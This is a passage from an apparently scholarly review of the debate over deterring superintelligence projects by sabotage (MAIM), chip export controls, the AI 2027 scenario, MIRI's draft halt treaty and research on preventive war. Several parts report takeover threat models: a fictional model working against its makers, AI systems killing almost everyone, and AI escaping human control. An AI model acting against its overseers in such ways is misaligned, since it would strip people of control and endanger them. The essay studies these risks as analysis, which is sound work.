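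Inspections are supposed to help with this. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to one another's data centres, so that they could tell a dangerous project from a site that only runs chatbots for customers. Since no government wants foreign inspectors to read its secrets, the paper suggests that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting and report only whether the site complied with the agreed limits, though it acknowledges that this is speculative.

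They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But this could also make an attack more likely, because a president might be less reluctant to bomb a data centre in a desert than one in a suburb.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI clusters should remain vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. By the same reasoning, a state that made its clusters invulnerable would alarm its rivals. They reject the kind of crash programme that Aschenbrenner wanted, because they think China would not wait quietly for it to succeed. Their theory also counts against Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, since a large lead would provoke sabotage.

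### Chip controls and the comparison with uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their strategy into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. MAIM is the whole of the deterrence part. Chip controls belong mainly to nonproliferation, which aims to keep powerful AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Such actors might use AI to engineer a biological weapon or hack critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should therefore know reliably where high-end chips are, by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and using security features such as geolocation, which lets a chip report its location. All nations have an interest in this, they write, which makes China a potential partner.

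They compare AI chips with enriched uranium and think computing resources now have similar strategic importance. In the nuclear era, states that secured uranium could enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. The comparison suits their choice of targets, because nuclear powers guard enriched uranium to keep it from terrorists and from states without the bomb, but restrain one another mostly by deterrence.

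*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chip controls and sabotage for different adversaries, so sabotage is not a fallback for when the controls fail. A state would disable a rival's project because of what the project was about to produce, and it would have the same reason to do so if chip sales had never been restricted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not argue that Washington should attack Chinese clusters once chips get past its export controls.

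Hendrycks and colleagues do not keep strictly to this division. One of their examples of smuggling is the movement of chips through Singapore to China, a great power. They criticise people who would let companies sell AI chips to adversaries, and they list export controls under competitiveness as well as nonproliferation. They also expect a nation's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has, which gives the United States a reason unrelated to terrorism to limit China's supply. They would therefore have China face chip controls and the threat of sabotage at the same time.

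*Superintelligence Strategy* also makes deterrence depend partly on export controls. The threat of sabotage can restrain governments that want to survive and can weigh the consequences of what they do, but it would not restrain a terrorist group or a reckless regime that had smuggled in enough chips to build a dangerous AI. The paper therefore counts measures against smuggling among the things that preserve MAIM. On this view, failing controls would undermine the standoff, whereas the fallback claim expects them to prompt an attack.

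The uranium comparison gives some support to a fallback claim about small states. The bombing of Iraq's reactor and the Stuxnet attack on Iran both aimed to keep a country from acquiring nuclear weapons, after restrictions on nuclear supplies had failed to reassure the attackers. If chips are like uranium, the closest match to those cases would be a pariah state that assembled a large cluster of AI chips.

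The history of uranium gives the claim less support when applied to great powers. During the Second World War the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's known uranium, partly to keep it from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union found its own supplies and tested a bomb in 1949. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but their government settled for deterrence.

### The order of events in *AI 2027*

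In April 2025, a month after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story in which the United States uses both chip controls and sabotage against China. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they approach superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, in which he correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports. The group based *AI 2027* partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

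By the middle of 2026 in the story, export controls and a lack of government support have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the compute that China adds in a year to smuggled chips. Despite the smuggling, the controls still hold China back, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese officials are the first in the story to discuss using force, and some suggest blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralise the West's advantage in chips.

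In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's newest model. The American president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent in retaliation for the theft, rather than in response to failed chip controls. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI compute to one heavily secured site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

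Plans for a strike appear in August, when the White House realises how quickly AI is improving itself. It first strengthens the chip export restrictions. It also makes contingency plans in case America's lead is threatened. One is to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan kinetic attacks on Chinese data centres "as a final option". Diplomats meanwhile consider what an arms control treaty might look like, though the administration prefers to increase its lead.

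This is the closest *AI 2027* comes to presenting attack as a fallback if export controls fail. The planners do list an attack as an option, after tighter controls and concentrating compute at home. But the White House wants the plan in case it loses its lead for any reason, and it asks for the plan while the controls are working. DeepCent is then two months behind, China has only 10 per cent of the world's compute, and the new restrictions make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

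Nobody carries the plan out. In October the public learns that OpenBrain's latest model may be working against its makers, and a joint committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down. Slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government negotiated a last-minute treaty or sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably require kinetic strikes. The story describes both options as "extreme and unlikely". In one of its two endings, the committee votes to continue, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, the president refuses, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

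In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and sabotage becomes routine on both sides. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them are slowing DeepCent by about 25 per cent by December 2027 and 40 per cent by February 2028. At those rates, work that would otherwise take China a year takes 16 months and then 20. DeepCent nevertheless stays close behind OpenBrain, and neither country abandons its project. Kokotajlo and colleagues thus imagine sabotage that delays a rival without achieving the deterrence that MAIM is meant to provide.

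China comes closer than the United States to starting a war in this ending. The American government has by now handed most of the other companies' compute to OpenBrain, which has five times as much as DeepCent, and Chinese leaders fear that the lead will become insurmountable. They want both sides to slow down, and they consider going to war if they cannot get a slowdown. Here *AI 2027* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* in a footnote for the parallel with nuclear deterrence. No war follows. Washington tightens its export controls yet again and requires location tracking in all chips, and in July 2028 the two countries accept a treaty that their AI systems have negotiated. The American government never treats attack as a replacement for chip controls, which it tightens after the first cyberattacks and again while the sabotage is going on.

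Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal was predictive accuracy. They do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, although they think slowing down is better than racing. They considered everything after 2026 much less certain than the earlier events, and thought that events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The Pentagon's plan is therefore a guess by well-informed people about what frightened officials would ask for. It has some value as a forecast, but it is not an argument that the officials would be right.

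In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned the group's forecast into a readable story, argued much as Aschenbrenner had that a country on course to get superintelligence second has a strong incentive to "flip the gameboard". He thought that if the United States were three months ahead, China might consider something as dramatic as kinetic strikes on American data centres, though the fear of coming second could also make a deal possible.

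## 2025: objections to deterrence by sabotage, the replies, and the treaty alternative

For MAIM to work, a country with a reason to attack must recognise the danger in time and act on it, and its rival must then give way instead of hitting back. Critics began to challenge these steps within weeks of the publication of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja is a colleague of Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, and the reply appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and the centre funds.

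### Three claims and two conclusions

After that reply, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, reviewed the whole dispute in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He reduces the case for MAIM to three claims and estimates how likely each is to be true. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

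1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70 per cent. He means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
2. If China expects that, it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

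Delaney separates two conclusions that Hendrycks and colleagues had not distinguished. The first is a forecast that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because Chinese threats or attacks will prevent it. The second is a recommendation that people try to get both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely course.

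Multiplying the three estimates gives the forecast a probability of about 25 per cent. Delaney does not spell out that the same estimates put the chance of damaging Chinese attacks at 42 per cent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down at about 17 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, two in five such confrontations would continue after the sabotage.

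They also do not describe successful deterrence, in which the threat alone prevents an attack. Delaney's second claim is true only if China's attacks delay the United States by six months. He adds that a US government that expected to be attacked and then to back down might decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

### Seeing the danger in time

About a week after the strategy appeared, three analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a commentary on it, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that either government would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by Mazarr, repeats their warning that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger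 balance of AI terror".

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, explains how such monitoring could fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was pursuing superintelligence. They might also count chips and data centres correctly but miss a new algorithm that mattered more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to build than its American competitors' models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. More spying would not necessarily help, because an agent who can monitor a project can usually also steal from it, and the other side cannot tell which the agent intends to do.

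Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without a theory of deterrence, governments would have equally poor visibility and no inspections or agreed steps of escalation to steady them. They add that in most projections, superintelligence arrives months or years after AI research is automated, which would give a rival time to notice.

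They are right that the fear would exist anyway. But a threat to disable dangerous projects works only if the government making it can tell which projects are dangerous, and the reply relies on inspections for that. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already described this part of the plan as circular, because a state obtains inspections by threatening to sabotage any project that crosses a line, yet cannot see whether a project has crossed it without inspections. MIRI thought a state might avoid this problem by threatening something easier to identify, such as harmless AI projects or property unrelated to AI, but called this unprecedented and compared it to blackmail.

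Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race. That gives two cautious governments a good reason to admit inspectors, but it does little to persuade a government with something to hide. The objection therefore still holds for that kind of government, which is where it matters most.

### Where to draw the line

MIRI tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and it must have the means and the will to respond. The rival must stand to lose more from the response than it could gain, and it must care about such losses. MIRI considered the line itself the weakest part of the plan.

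AI research becomes automated gradually, so a rival can advance in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing. Developers also cannot easily stay away from the line while they improve their products, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. A model's abilities can also grow after training in ways its makers did not foresee. If the line is full automation, a state that waits for a rival to cross it will have very little time left to respond.

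Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they would treat a huge fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI on its own as clear grounds for disruption. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. They note that American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They write that if talks fail to make a line clear, the first mild acts of sabotage will show where it is. Delaney similarly argues that NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would shoot.

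These examples are a reply to critics who think a vague threat cannot deter. They are less convincing as parallels to AI, because both sides would notice a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace. The automation of research happens inside a company's computers, and the two governments could sincerely disagree about whether that automation had gone too far, even after one of them had attacked.

MIRI proposed to solve this by drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Other governments can monitor those far more easily, though the earlier line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. Under MAIM, the grounds for attack are what a project is about to produce, whereas under MIRI's proposal they could be that a country has assembled enough chips. The failure of chip controls could then itself trigger the use of force. However,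 MIRI wanted to hold back advanced AI everywhere, so its argument doesn't support a government enforcing such a line only against its rival.

### Retaliation

A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. A missile strike would be riskier than a cyberattack. According to Delaney, China apparently has no long-range missile that Washington would recognise in flight as non-nuclear, so the United States might mistake a limited strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

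Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, in which a state must know whom to retaliate against. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. This answers the complaint about attribution, but not the fear that the victim will retaliate. Their own example weakens their case, because the ambiguous nuclear threat they credit with protecting the American power grid is the same one Wildeford and Delaney expect to protect American data centres from sabotage.

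The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the pursuit of total dominance. They regard sabotage as self-defence, which they say can be proportionate when a rival seeks the power to override everyone else's nuclear deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments currently consider training a model normal and a missile strike on a data centre outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that once security officials understand superintelligence, a government will have no difficulty justifying sabotage to people at home or abroad.

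This is a prediction about political legitimacy, and it resembles the expectation claim except in its cause. Hendrycks and Khoja think fear of superintelligence, not chip controls, will make attacks acceptable. Their evidence is a single historical analogy. Even if they are right about world opinion, the attacked country decides whether to retaliate, and its government is likely to be the last to accept that the attack was justified.

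### Driving projects underground

Wildeford and Delaney also warn that a threatened government could protect its projects by dispersing them, burying them or hiding their progress. They outline a strategy in which the United States would do this deliberately, by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and making it difficult for China to judge where or when to strike. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines and an agreed ladder of escalation.

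Delaney argues that the two approaches call for very different data centres. Supporters of MAIM, who already favour remote sites, should also stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and use hacking instead of missile strikes. Those who want the United States to race ahead should favour fortified sites and training spread over many locations.

Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that hardening data centres is slow and expensive, and add that frontier data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Money and time spent on protection would not go into research, so the threat of sabotage would slow a project even if nobody carried it out. If a state hardened its sites anyway and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" that its intentions were belligerent and could consider stronger measures.

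The point about cost is persuasive for the data centres of 2025, but the inference that protecting them signals belligerence is much weaker. A government whose rivals openly prepare to sabotage its data centres has an obvious defensive reason to protect them. If those rivals read the protection as proof of guilt, they will be tempted to attack before it is finished, and MAIM was designed to prevent such hurried decisions. One defender of the strategy, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that poor visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought neither was a serious problem yet, while security was terrible and frontier data centres were few.

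### Delay without defeat

Sabotage destroys some equipment and some months of work but the government survives, whereas a nuclear war could destroy the state that started it. Rehman and colleagues concluded that even a credible threat might not deter a state, since it would lose about as much by halting its programme as by having it attacked.

MIRI traces the same weakness to MAIM's reliance on denial, the threat that a project will fail, rather than on punishment. When the prize is enormous, denial deters only if it is nearly certain. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 50 times the project's cost. If that cost is all it would lose by failing, it should proceed whenever it sees more than a 2 per cent chance of success. Governments are usually more cautious than this calculation implies, as MIRI acknowledges, but they may be less cautious if they think that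 coming second means subjugation.

MIRI doubted that sabotage could be made nearly certain to work. Developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, which MIRI counts as a success, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, including those connected with *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but not stopping them. A threat strong enough to deter would probably have to extend to things outside AI. It would then be a threat of punishment, with a much greater risk of war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's plan involves fewer targets because it aims to stop a particular frontier project rather than a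 whole industry, but the surviving industry could start again.

MAIM's proponents reply that it can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They argue that escalating sabotage would show a rival how seriously others took its project, push it towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defence. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold off a destabilising bid for superintelligence "for some years", until governments have a better arrangement that they can verify.

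The theory that survives the reply is more modest than its name suggests. It offers a delay of uncertain length instead of an "assured" malfunction, and the value of that delay depends on whether governments use it to reach an agreement. Rehman and colleagues also overstate their case, since a government that halts keeps its data centres, avoids a conflict and may get its rival to halt in return. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also be willing to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to stop.

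### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr would drop the threats. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single breakthrough would let one country disarm the others. Testing discoveries and manufacturing weapons takes years, however capable the AI. If he is right, a country that attacked preventively would be taking a terrible risk to avert a danger that was not imminent.

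Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign projects and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society and AI industry harder to cripple by dispersing, concealing and defending data centres and by preparing essential services to keep running through a disruption. Mazarr argues that this is closer to the real lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it. He thinks MAIM reverses this by making first strikes routine. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), co-written by another of the RAND critics, also proposes a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

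Hidden and hardened data centres would reassure a government that followed Mazarr's advice, but one that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's would be alarmed by them and see them as a sign of guilt. The underlying disagreement is about how quickly a lead in AI could grow. If automated research could turn a lead of a few months into total dominance, a promise not to attack would do little to protect the side that was behind. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States once it was dominant. Mazarr admits that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief even if it was false.

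His plan is also hard to reconcile with compute denial. He wants the United States to feel secure because it has not fallen behind. By the same reasoning, China would feel secure if it kept up, but chip controls are meant to stop it from keeping up.

### The case for stopping everyone

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rejected the assumption that anyone could win such a race. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues at length, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2023, that superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction.

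Training an AI system adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read them well enough to know what the system is trying to achieve, let alone set its goals by hand. If a system were much more capable than people and its goals did not specifically include their survival, it could kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of something else it was doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty is slightly more cautious than the book's title and calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

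On this view, MAIM protects a balance of power that would still end in disaster if the great powers advanced far enough together, and an American victory would be no better than a Chinese one. Two months after the book, MIRI's governance team published a draft of the agreement it thought the argument required, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team proposes a halt that could last for decades. Its case does not depend on sharing the book's confidence, because it thinks a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough to halt.

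### How the draft agreement works

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used for a model released in late 2024. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

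The draft makes those limits enforceable by controlling the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Governments would keep registers of these chips, update the registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so someone who stayed just below the chip limit would need nearly two years to reach the banned level.

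Chip limits would not be enough on their own, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could match one 27 times larger today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about this, but they see no other way to stop progress made without additional chips.

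Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same rule and justifies it by citing the safety of "all life on Earth". These export controls would apply to any country that refused inspection, whereas the American controls target a particular rival.

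### Who may use force

If export controls fail to contain a country outside the agreement, or if a government or company is found working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues then allow them to escalate to other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Article XII of the draft calls these measures Protective Actions, and a separate process for settling disputes is meant to prevent unnecessary ones. Gathering chips into known facilities would make such actions easier, because members could monitor and disable the chips. Scher and colleagues expect the threat of having chips disabled to discourage violations.

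The draft treaty follows the same sequence as the fallback claim, with controls first, then pressure, then sabotage or force if the project continues. It differs from a plan to preserve one country's lead because the attackers would have accepted the same limits on their own AI. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

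The draft also replaces the vaguest judgement in MAIM, whether a rival's research has become intolerable, with a rule that any unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors and chip registers would supply evidence that a state acting alone would have to get from spies. False alarms would still be possible, but the accused country could respond by letting inspectors in.

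The draft leaves more of the decision to attack with individual members. Its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, sets policy, approves surprise inspections and oversees the technical staff. It can take new decisions only if all its members agree, and authorising an attack is not among its listed powers. Scher and colleagues instead describe countries using the means at their disposal, and the United States and China enforcing the agreement in parallel. A member might therefore still attack based on its own reading of the evidence, although the rules, inspections and earlier penalties would make it easier for others to check that reading.

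Washington and Beijing could act together against a small country that ignored the agreement. If one of them broke it, however, the violator could block the council's response, and the other would have to decide alone whether to sabotage a nuclear power, as it would under MAIM. The draft agreement would give the country making that decision better evidence and more warning, but no safer way to attack. A country outside the agreement would face force under rules it had never accepted, which was also a problem with Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal.

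Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and create some tools that authoritarian governments could misuse. They suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. When their paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will to adopt the agreement did not exist.

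## 2025 and 2026: research on whether a state would attack first

MAIM and MIRI's draft treaty both assume that a government would attack a foreign AI project if it were frightened enough. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined that assumption for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked what governments would do if rapid progress towards AGI continued, but made no technical forecasts of their own.

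Political scientists often trace preventive war to a promise that nobody can enforce. A country that is growing stronger can offer its rival good terms today, but nothing will force it to keep them once it is the stronger side. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

### Four variables

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables to assess the danger, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The first is the shift in power that leaders expect, including how fast it will come and how long it will last. The second is how well an attack would work, and the third is what the attacker would lose by it. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, as a war or as intolerable demands once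 the rival is stronger.

Chip controls affect at least two of these variables in opposite directions. If they work, they make the shift that Washington fears smaller and slower. But they also give Chinese leaders who see them as containment more reason to think that a stronger United States would make intolerable demands.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later version adds that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. A country that is behind has less reason to risk an attack if armies and economies absorb AI slowly, because it has time to catch up, and more reason if AI systems start to improve themselves and the military balance changes within months.

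A leader who chose war would need to believe that the shift was irreversible, that the rival meant to destroy the country, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war that destroyed the country anyway. Few leaders are likely to believe all of that, which fits the low estimate. But the estimate covers only war, so it is little guide to the likelihood of covert sabotage that damages a cluster without starting a war.

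### Whether the leader or the laggard attacks

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to war. They found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Aschenbrenner and Scott Alexander had instead expected the state about to come second to have the strongest reason to strike.

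The leader is plausibly the more dangerous of the two, because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may be able to use it in the attack. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may soon be much stronger.

Players in at least one strategy game have behaved more as Aschenbrenner expected. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, in which teams usually represent governments, such as those of China and the United States, and others in the AI race. According to the game's developers, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the developers have grown more worried about this over time. The result is a reason not to assume that a state that is behind won't attack, although "sometimes" could still mean less often than leaders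 would attack, and players don't face real retaliation.

The finding about monopolies gives the fallback claim some support. If the United States had AGI and China did not, chip controls would help preserve the US monopoly, and a serious leak would threaten it. Burdette and Demelash consider this the more dangerous situation. If controls failed before anyone had AGI, the United States would have no monopoly to protect. An attack would then aim to prevent a Chinese monopoly, and they think that situation is less likely to lead to war.

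Laboratory evidence supports parts of this framework. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, a rising power made an offer, and a declining power either accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning a fight increased between the stages. Preventive wars were less common when this increase was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself to future terms. Communication and repeated play also reduced them, and high fighting costs almost eliminated them if the first offer was generous enough. Laboratory volunteers are a poor substitute for heads of government, but these results suggest that a large shift in power need not lead to war if the two sides can talk and fighting costs are high.

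*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in the model they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that would harm both countries, such as the misuse or spread of dangerous AI.

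The first result depends on the payoffs. Theorists define a prisoner's dilemma so that it ends in mutual betrayal. Sabotage would stop being the best choice if retaliation harmed the attacker more than the sabotage helped it. Root also reaches a different conclusion about repetition from Abbink's team. This may be because repetition restrains players who expect to need each other later, and a government that thinks AGI will settle the contest for good does not expect that.

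### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes the assumption behind all of these arguments that coming second in the race to AGI could be disastrous. He argues that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed country that lacked AGI, or coerce that country on matters it considered vital. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

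Fearon writes that to escape nuclear deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same two possibilities in mind when they warned of a "strategic monopoly".

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The other side could make the task harder by adding decoys or by moving its forces at random, which no amount of intelligence could predict. A perfect defence would be harder still, since missiles can change course unpredictably and a determined state could find other ways to deliver a bomb.

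Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. Today its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous, and it has kept them despite the vastly larger American arsenal. Since the economic gap between the United States and North Korea has not made North Korea submit, Fearon sees little reason to think that AI-driven growth would let one nuclear power dominate another.

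He compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. So getting AGI first would bring less military advantage than advocates of a race suppose, and fear of a rival's lead does not justify extreme measures.

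Fearon concedes that AI could improve conventional weapons and cyberattacks, and that countries might respond to new threats against their nuclear forces by building more weapons or adopting riskier procedures. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Delaney also gives the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as one reason to doubt that superintelligence would be decisive.

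Fearon's argument is a strong reply to the fear of conquest, but a much weaker one to the fear that an AI system will escape human control, on which he says he has no considered view. Yudkowsky's case for air strikes rested on that second fear, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it as a second reason for sabotage. Fearon's argument also applies only to countries with secure nuclear forces.

In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that an AI monopoly would last long enough to matter. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and think uncertainty about the size of any lead would discourage dramatic action. If they are right, the most dangerous situation identified by Burdette and Demelash might never arise.

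### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and an early critic of MAIM, argues in his chapter that a state might attack despite Fearon's argument, because governments act on what they expect AGI to do. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that an American system was about to make China's nuclear forces useless, they would have the same reason to attack as if it were true. Mueller compares their possible position to that of Japan's leaders in 1941, who saw no acceptable future in the status quo and began a disastrous war.

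Mueller does not conclude that a state would attack. He notes that hostility between states is common but rarely leads to war, and that leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first. It could copy the technology through espionage and try to make better use of it, in which case bombing the laboratories developing it would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

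RAND's exercises offer some evidence that beliefs change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

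Participants often wanted to invest more in AI and relax energy regulations, and some suggested giving American laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an important advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

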